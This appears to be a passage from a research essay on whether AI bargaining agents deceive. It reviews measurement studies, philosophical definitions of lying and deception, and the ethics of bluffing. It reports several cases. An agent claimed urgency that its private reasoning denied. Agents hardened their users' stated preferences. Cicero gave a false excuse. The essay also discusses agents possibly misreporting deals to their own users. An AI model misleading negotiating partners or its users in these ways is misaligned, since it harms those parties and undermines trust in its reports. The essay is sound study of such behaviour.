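Using the same reward in bargaining would create another problem. Belief misalignment keeps falling as the listener learns more, so the reward encourages a speaker to disclose facts as well as to avoid misleading the listener. A house seller can reasonably tell a buyer about the garage, but a negotiator who reveals exactly what each item is worth to them becomes easy to exploit, as Gratch and colleagues pointed out. An agent trained on this reward might stop demanding books it doesn't value, but it might also reveal that it would accept a single hat.

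One remedy would be to penalize increases in the listener's error without rewarding decreases. An agent could then keep its values private without being penalized. The researchers would have to apply the penalty after each message, since otherwise an agent could mislead the listener, correct the false belief later, and avoid the penalty.

### Counting misconduct by recent models

Pan and colleagues instead listed specific kinds of misconduct for a judge to look for. In 11,200 runs of their seven games, they compared agents that received their user's preferences as written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user during the negotiation, who also had to approve the final deal.

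The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for three kinds of misconduct toward the other side: inaccurate claims about the state of the negotiation, unsupported urgency, and terms outside the scope of the game. In one conversation, an agent warned that both sides would end up with nothing if they kept taking small steps, but it had noted in its private reasoning that 30 turns remained and that there was no urgency.

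The share of agents that engaged in at least one of these behaviors rose from 2.6% to 5.5% when a user was present. Negotiations with a user also lasted longer, which accounted for about a third of the increase. The rate rose even without substantive advice from the user, reaching 3.7% when the user gave their preferences at the start and answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you."

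Whether an agent misled the other side had almost no correlation with its payout. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, though having a user made no significant difference in the game with books, hats and balls.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as misconduct. Pan and colleagues excluded preference hardening because they think it may be a legitimate negotiating tactic. In one example of hardening, a user described their target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

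Preference hardening rose from 2.92% of negotiations without a user to 17.35% with one. If Pan and colleagues had counted it as misconduct, the misconduct rate with a user would have been at least 17.35%, more than three times the figure they report. Preference hardening correlated only weakly with payout (0.08).

The choice of judge could also greatly change the rate of misconduct a study reports from the same conversations. One of the researchers labeled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand, and the team compared four candidate judge models with these labels using the F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.898 for individual turns, while none of the other three models scored above 0.463.

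These results don't show whether feigning interest helps a negotiator. Most of the misconduct toward the other side consisted of inaccurate claims about the negotiation, such as misstating how far an offer had moved, and many of these may have been honest mistakes. The judge also had instructions not to treat a counterproposal alone as evidence of a misunderstanding, so it would normally not count a misleading demand.

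Strict feigned interest wasn't possible in the two games about dividing items, because every item had some value to both players, so an agent that demanded an item and then conceded it always gave up something of value. Each book, hat and ball was worth at least 1 point, and each package of food, water or firewood in the camping game was worth at least 3.

### What a direct count would require

The count suggested earlier for the 2017 dialogues needs scenarios in which an item is worthless to the agent, along with an exact record of what each proposal asks for. It would give this rate:

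feigned-interest rate = conversations with a demand and later concession of a worthless item / all conversations in which the agent has a worthless item

Researchers should include conversations that end without a deal in the denominator when they calculate how often an agent misleads its partner. They should also report demands that the agent never withdraws, because an agent that asks for books it does not value has sent a false signal even if it ends up with them.

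The necessary data may already exist. Abdulhai and colleagues list 3,996 possible pairs of value functions for their item game. In 1,620 of those pairs (41%), at least one item is worthless to a given negotiator. If they sampled the pairs evenly, about 1,370 of their 3,372 conversations would be suitable for counting.

Researchers would still have to extract the proposals from the text. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a similar method for the board game Diplomacy. It converts players' proposed deals into a logical form, then uses an agent's value function to estimate what each deal is worth. These estimates, combined with features of the text, detected human deception with high precision, whereas a language model asked to find deception flagged many truthful messages. Pan and colleagues' framework avoids the extraction step because agents have to submit exact quantities with each proposal.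 Researchers could set the value of one item to zero and count demands for it automatically.

To link the behavior to training on points, researchers would also need to know how often it occurs before training and among people, and the 2017 paper reports neither rate. Repeating each scenario with the item worth 1 point, as suggested for the 2017 agents, would help distinguish feigned interest from greed.

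To find out whether the demand misleads the partner, researchers could ask the partner to estimate the item's value to the agent just before the demand, just after it, and again after the concession. With human partners, they could ask some people only at the end, in case the questions make people suspicious. They should also record what the partner gives up in return for the item. If partners raise their estimates after the demand but concede no more than partners who heard an honest request, the demand has misled them without benefiting the agent.

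## Whether feigned interest counts as deception

Even if researchers tracked how a demand for worthless books changes a partner's beliefs, they would still need a definition of deception to decide whether the agent had deceived anyone. The definitions in use conflict on the best-known case, the 2017 conversation in which the agent asked for everything except the ball and then settled for the two hats.

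Even if the demand was deceptive, it may not have been wrong, and it may not show a general tendency to deceive. A poker player who bluffs is trying to deceive the other players, but few people think this is wrong, and fewer would conclude from it that the player lies to friends.

### An offer is not a statement

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted one is that you lie if you make a statement to another person that you believe to be false and intend them to believe.

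The agent's opening message doesn't meet this definition because it proposes a trade. A proposal, like a command or a question, isn't a statement, so it can't be a lie. The agent's next message did state that it needed the hats. If a program can need anything, that was true, because the hats were worth all 10 of its points.

The person's false remark that the ball would give them nothing is more plausibly a lie. The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe they are addressing a person. The remark can meet this condition even though the partner was a program, because Lewis and colleagues had told the workers they were talking to other people. But the remark may have been a mistake or an exaggeration, and some definitions of lying exclude exaggeration.

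The agent's messages aren't lies even if the definition of lying leaves out belief and intention. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (Kim et al., 2021) opens with the 2017 report of feigned interest as an example of why lying by AI systems is a concern. The paper's loosest definition, given in an appendix, leaves out both conditions and says that a program sends a "lying report" if it systematically sends a proposition that is not true. The agent's two bargaining messages contain no false proposition, so the paper's opening example doesn't meet this definition.

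### What asking for the books suggests

People can mislead each other without saying anything false. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. John will probably conclude that she hasn't seen him.

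The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant, and they use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. Some philosophers count a deliberately false implicature as a lie, while others call it misleading.

A demand can similarly suggest that the speaker values the item, because people don't usually ask for things they have no use for. The agent could have cancelled that suggestion without contradicting itself by adding that it didn't care about the books. The addition would have sounded odd, which is a sign that the demand alone suggested that the agent did care.

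However, the suggestion was fairly weak in this conversation, because the agent asked for "everything else" without singling out the books. A listener could reasonably take that request to mean "I want as much as I can get". A message such as "I need the books" would have been much more specific, and also false. Grice's reasoning also assumes that speakers cooperate, and bargainers do so only partly.

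A misleading suggestion is deception only if it succeeds. According to the encyclopedia, you can lie to someone who doesn't believe you, but you deceive them only if they end up with a false belief (or, on some definitions, without a true one). Nobody asked the person in the 2017 conversation how much they thought the agent valued the books, so even with an agreed definition, we would lack a fact needed to apply it.

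### Whether the agent meant to mislead

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In his encyclopedia entry, James Mahon adds that the deceiver must cause the belief by producing evidence, which excludes planting it by brain surgery. A demand for books can serve as evidence of wanting them, so the harder question is whether the agent intended to mislead.

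Lewis and colleagues wrote that deceit requires hypothesizing the other agent's beliefs, which is a demanding standard. The rollouts their agent used to choose messages don't clearly meet it, because they predict the partner's words and the agent's points but don't separately represent what the partner thinks the agent wants, or even what the items are worth to the partner.

The network might still have learned something that works like an estimate of its partner's beliefs, since this could help it predict replies. The researchers didn't report testing for this, and the network could have made the same predictions from ordinary patterns in human dialogues.

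Alon and colleagues built a simulated buyer that can calculate how its actions will affect a seller's beliefs. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it while the seller watches. The seller infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices, and the buyer then purchases one. Before its first choice, a sophisticated buyer works out what the seller would infer from each option and what prices would follow. It may then walk to the fruit it likes less if the later saving is large enough.

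This buyer's choice depends directly on a belief it expects to create in the seller. Alon and colleagues contrast such deception with deception learned by trial and error, and note that agents that learn this way can be easy to trick. The 2017 agent falls between the two, because it planned ahead using a model of its partner, but that model predicted the partner's words rather than its beliefs.

### Defining intention by behavior

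Another approach defines belief and intention by how an agent would act if circumstances changed, without referring to anything in its mind. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain a definition of this kind from earlier work by Ward and others. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it meets three conditions:

1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
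2. The second agent believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The first agent does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. The test is whether the agent would have been willing to take the other course if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

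In one example game, a defender is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender but sees only whether the defender stands its ground or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreating.

A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness, so the attacker attacks and the defender gets 1 point. If it stands its ground, the attacker assumes it is strong and leaves it alone, so the defender gets 2 points. But if the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat, because it would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for standing its ground. This shows that it stood its ground to prevent the attack. The attacker acts on the false belief that the defender is strong, so this is deception.

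The same test applies to the books and hats. The false proposition is that the books are worth something to the agent, and the decision is the person's choice to accept the deal that gave the agent both hats.

If the person would have held out for a hat after learning that the books were worthless to the agent, they falsely believed that the agent valued the books. If they would have accepted the deal anyway, they had no belief about the books under this definition. This is strange if the person was privately convinced that the agent loved books, but it makes the definition usable for programs.

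The agent meets the condition for intention only if it chose the false demand because doing so would make the person more likely to accept the two-hat deal. If the person was certain to accept that deal, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the false demand to an honest opening that asks only for the hats, because both would lead to 10 points. Researchers could test the agent's intention by replacing the simulated partner in the rollouts with one that always ends up accepting the two-hat deal. If the agent then asked for the books much less often, it had probably been asking for them because of the effect on the partner.

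The third condition is easy to meet, since the agent only has to lack the belief that the books are worth something to it. It doesn't have to represent them as worthless.

This approach treats a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The 2017 network is fixed after training, so without rollouts it would keep making the same demands even if people stopped responding to them. Only further training could change that, so any intention in this sense would belong to the network together with its training process. With rollouts, the agent can change its choice immediately, but only when its simulation changes.

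Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method removed the agent's influence over the other player's decision during training. This made the defender honest, but in a second game, where the agent could earn points only by informing the other player, it learned nothing. A negotiator trained this way would have the same problem, since it has to influence its partner to get a deal. The other method checked each new policy for deception and rejected those that failed. It produced honest, successful agents in both games, but it had to test every possible situation and start from a policy already known to be safe, which is much harder in a conversation than in a game with a few moves.

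Some writers object to using words such as "intend" for programs. Kim and colleagues say it seems far-fetched that a conversational agent can do something intentionally, though they add that this depends on the definition of intention. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat such words as metaphors. *AI Deception* acknowledges that it is hard to discuss deception in AI systems without "psychologizing them".

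The behavioral definition answers part of this objection by replacing each mental word with a test that someone could run. But readers may still infer that an agent that passes planned to fool someone the way a person would, when the test shows only that the agent's demand depends on the demand's effects.

### Deception without intention

Chisholm and Feehan, whose 1977 paper Kim and colleagues use for their main definition of lying, thought that deception could be unintentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that you deceive someone if you cause or allow them to have a false belief, or to lose or fail to gain a true one. By this definition, if the person came to believe that the agent wanted the books, the agent deceived them, whatever produced the demand.

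This definition is too broad to separate feigned interest from ordinary discretion. An agent that keeps its values to itself allows its partner to go without a true belief, so the definition would count it as a deceiver too. The encyclopedia also describes an objection to this part of the definition, which is that keeping someone ignorant isn't the same as deceiving them.

Biologists need a definition of deception that doesn't require intention but still excludes accidents. Some fireflies imitate the mating signals of another species and eat the males that respond, but nobody thinks the fireflies reason about what those males believe. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore proposed that a signal is deceptive if it systematically gives the receiver misleading information and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

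In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (the philosopher Peter Lewis, not the Facebook researcher) explain why a definition of deception can require that the sender benefit instead of that it intend to mislead. If a misleading signal benefits its sender, a process such as natural selection will reinforce it, so the signal doesn't recur by accident. Training a bargaining agent on points could reinforce misleading signals in the same way. However, because of the credit assignment problem, a demand can become more common during training without having benefited the agent by misleading its partner.

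Skyrms measures the benefit by comparing what each side gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth. The table shows three things the person in the 2017 conversation might have done if they had known the books were worthless to the agent.

| What an informed person would have done | Agent's points | Person's points | Agent's gain from the false belief | Person's loss from it |
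|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the same deal | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Insisted on one hat each | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Walked away in annoyance | 0 | 0 | 10 | −6 |

In the first case, the demand is not deceptive, because the false belief did not affect the points. In the second, it is deceptive, provided the agent does this systematically. The third is harder to classify, because the false belief would have saved a deal that was good for both sides, so the agent would not have gained at the person's expense. The demand would not be deceptive on Skyrms's definition, but it would be on the simpler view that Fallis and Lewis endorse, which requires only that the sender benefit from misleading the receiver.

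Fallis and Lewis also argue that Skyrms counts too many signals as misleading. On his definition, a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of anything false. They imagine a species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. If an amphibious female signals that she is either terrestrial or amphibious, she has told the truth and ruled out a false possibility. But the probability that she is terrestrial rises from one third to one half, so the signal counts as misleading.

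The agent's honest message about the hats would have the same problem. It raises the probability of the true values (5 points for each hat and nothing for the rest), but also of false ones, such as 4 points for each hat and 2 for the ball. If a statement that reveals some of the truth can count as misleading, Skyrms's measure can't reliably separate an honest request for hats from a false demand for books.

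Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares the beliefs a message produces with those the speaker could have produced by saying something else. Let *m* be the message sent and *n* an alternative that leaves the listener giving the truth some probability. The message *m* is deceptive if

beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (beliefs that give the truth no chance)

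where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1. In other words, the listener's beliefs after *m* are a diluted version of the better beliefs they could have had.

Suppose the person starts 45% sure that the books are worthless to the agent, and would become 90% sure if the agent said so. If the agent says nothing, the person stays at 45%, which is the 90% belief diluted by half (*p* = 0.5). Silence is therefore deceptive on this definition. Belief misalignment would be zero here, because the person's beliefs haven't changed.

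Like Chisholm and Feehan's definition, Sobel's therefore covers both withholding and feigned interest. It excludes cases in which the listener ignores the speaker. If the person would not have believed anything the agent said about the books, the agent could not have deceived them about the books.

*AI Deception* uses a looser standard. It defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and it does not require a system to have beliefs or goals in the literal sense. An agent that only followed a rule of asking for nearly everything and then dropping whatever was worth least could therefore still be deceptive. But such demands would have to regularly mislead people, and training for points would have to explain them, and the 2017 paper doesn't establish either.

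*AI Deception* also suggests asking whether people would call the behavior deceptive if a human did it. People have long disagreed about whether feigning interest is deceptive in human bargaining.

### Bluffing as an accepted part of bargaining

In 1968, Albert Carr defended bluffing in the *Harvard Business Review* by comparing business to poker. Poker players don't expect each other to be truthful about their cards, and Carr argued that business, like poker, has its own rules, which differ from those of private life.

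The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to someone other than a client. But the official commentary says that, by convention, negotiators don't ordinarily treat some remarks as statements of material fact, including estimates of the value someone places on the subject of a deal and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept. Exaggerating how much one wants the books would plausibly count as an estimate of value. A remark can still mislead someone even if the rules permit it.

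Under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of lying, some bluffs aren't lies, because a speaker lies only in a context where they guarantee the truth of what they say. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits, and each knows that the other does so. Neither guarantees that a stated limit is real, so a false one isn't a lie. Another philosopher, Roy Sorensen, disagrees because he thinks a negotiator can tell a bald-faced lie even when nobody is fooled.

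Carson has argued that misstating one's position in a negotiation is usually acceptable only as self-defense, when one has good reason to think that the other side is doing the same. This would not easily excuse the 2017 agent, because it made its demand in the first message, before the person had said anything.

Kim and colleagues apply a similar standard to chatbots. They argue that a false statement is wrong when the speaker has invited the listener to trust it. In their example, a car dealer tells a customer that he can't find the car in the area for less than $25,000, then offers it for $24,500. The customer claims to have a budget of $20,000. Both are lying about their limits, but neither has invited the other to trust these claims. But if the dealer falsely says that a mechanic has recently certified the airbags, the lie is wrong, because customers can reasonably trust what a dealer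 says about safety.

Kim and colleagues also argue that refusing to bluff can hurt both sides. In another example, a dealer truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest possible price. The customer assumes this is an opening position, offers $26,000, and leaves disappointed when the dealer won't go lower. They conclude that a chatbot that never lies may do worse for everyone than one that lies only where people expect it. But the customer doubted the honest dealer because other dealers had made such claims hard to believe, so the example shows a cost of widespread bluffing as much as a cost of honesty.

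Their examples all involve false statements, so they don't directly settle whether an agent may demand things it doesn't want. The natural extension is to ask whether the partner had been invited to treat a demand as a sign of real interest. There is a fair case that the partner in the 2017 game had not been. The interface for collecting the human dialogues showed workers the instruction "Try hard to get as many points as you can!", so each player had reason to expect the other to ask for a lot.

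If an agent gains by appearing to sacrifice something it had demanded, the other person must have believed the demand to some extent. This counts against one common defense of feigned interest, that nobody is fooled.

In a model that Kim and colleagues use, λ is the weight a customer gives to what a chatbot says, from 0 if the customer ignores it to 1 if the customer relies on nothing else. Each extra dollar of exaggeration raises the customer's estimate of a product's value by λ dollars. The chatbot profits by exaggerating more until the expected cost of another dollar of exaggeration, such as damage to the company's reputation, reaches λ dollars. Kim and colleagues consider the exaggeration acceptable when λ is zero, but the chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating.

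When λ is above zero, customers may still allow for the exaggeration they expect. Sobel makes the same point about inflated letters of recommendation, which are lies but don't deceive readers who discount them correctly. An honest referee's candidate would suffer because readers would discount that letter too. A negotiator could similarly justify inflated demands as keeping up with everyone else. But this doesn't justify an agent inflating its demands more than its partner expects, which training on points would favor if partners were slow to notice.

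A more promising version of the defense relies on consent. Bluffing in poker is fair, even when it works, because players accept that they will sometimes be fooled. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that negotiators implicitly consent to misleading claims about price limits because they know the risk. On this view, feigned interest can be deceptive without being wrong, but only if the partner knows that the negotiation allows it.

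### Partners who think they are bargaining with a person

The workers who bargained with the 2017 agents consented, at most, to bargain with another person. Believing that the agent was human didn't necessarily make its demand more misleading. If people expect human strangers to ask for too much, the workers would have discounted the agent's demand too. That false belief also came from the researchers' instructions, not from the agent's bargaining.

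Still, the workers couldn't consider how the agent differed from a person. A human player might be embarrassed to insist on something useless, or might get tired and settle. The agent had neither limit. It had also practiced on thousands of simulated conversations, while its partner might have been playing for the first time. Someone can accept the risk of a bluff from another amateur without accepting it from a program that selects its messages for their effect on the final score.

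Telling people that they are negotiating with an AI could make its feigned interest more misleading. *AI Deception* recommends "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to make AI systems and their outputs clearly distinguishable from people and their work. But Kim and colleagues suggest that people may trust negotiation chatbots on every subject, including price, where they would be suspicious of a human seller. A chatbot also gives no nonverbal signals, such as avoiding eye contact, that might warn them. If people do trust chatbots more, labeling one as an AI could make them believe its demands more readily.

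Expectations also vary between countries. Kim and colleagues argue that a lie about price can be acceptable in the United States but wrong in a Scandinavian country, where people may expect negotiators to disclose their preferences from the start. They propose surveying people about what they expect from human and AI negotiators, with questions such as how strongly they believe that a stated price is really the lowest. A similar survey could ask what people infer when an agent demands an item, telling some respondents that the agent is a program and others that it is a person.

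The consent argument applies only if a notice describes the agent's conduct as well as its identity, for example by stating that the agent may ask for things its user doesn't want. Such a notice would reduce the agent's gains from the tactic, so a company that profits from feigned interest has a reason not to provide one.

### From one tactic to a general tendency

Even a clear case of feigned interest would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves elsewhere. The 2017 agents could discuss only books, hats and balls, so they had no other setting in which to deceive anyone. They also sometimes immediately gave away items that were worthless to them, so a fixed tendency to mislead would not explain their behavior well even within the game.

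*AI Deception* describes many other systems that misled people or opponents. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game *StarCraft II*, sent troops to places as a distraction rather than to attack them. These examples make it more plausible that training a program to win will produce misleading moves when they help it win. But each program was trained for one game, so these examples can't show that a program that learns to mislead in one setting will do so in others.

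Similar behavior can also have different causes. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero, the *Diplomacy* agent, where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* suggests that this lie may have helped by making Cicero seem human. A simpler explanation is that its language model had learned such excuses from human players. Counting both this reply and a feigned interest in books as signs of one deceptive tendency would conflate imitation with a possible effect of reward.

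Whether feigned interest counts as deception matters more for language models, because the same network can negotiate, advise a customer and report back to the user it represents. To test for a general tendency to mislead, researchers could train two copies of a model on bargaining games that differ only in whether feigned interest earns extra points. They could then give both copies unrelated tasks in which misleading someone would help, and check whether the copy rewarded for feigning interest misleads people more often. They should also test what each copy tells its own user about the negotiation, since a user might be happy for an agent to bluff the other side but not to misreport what it gave up to get the deal.
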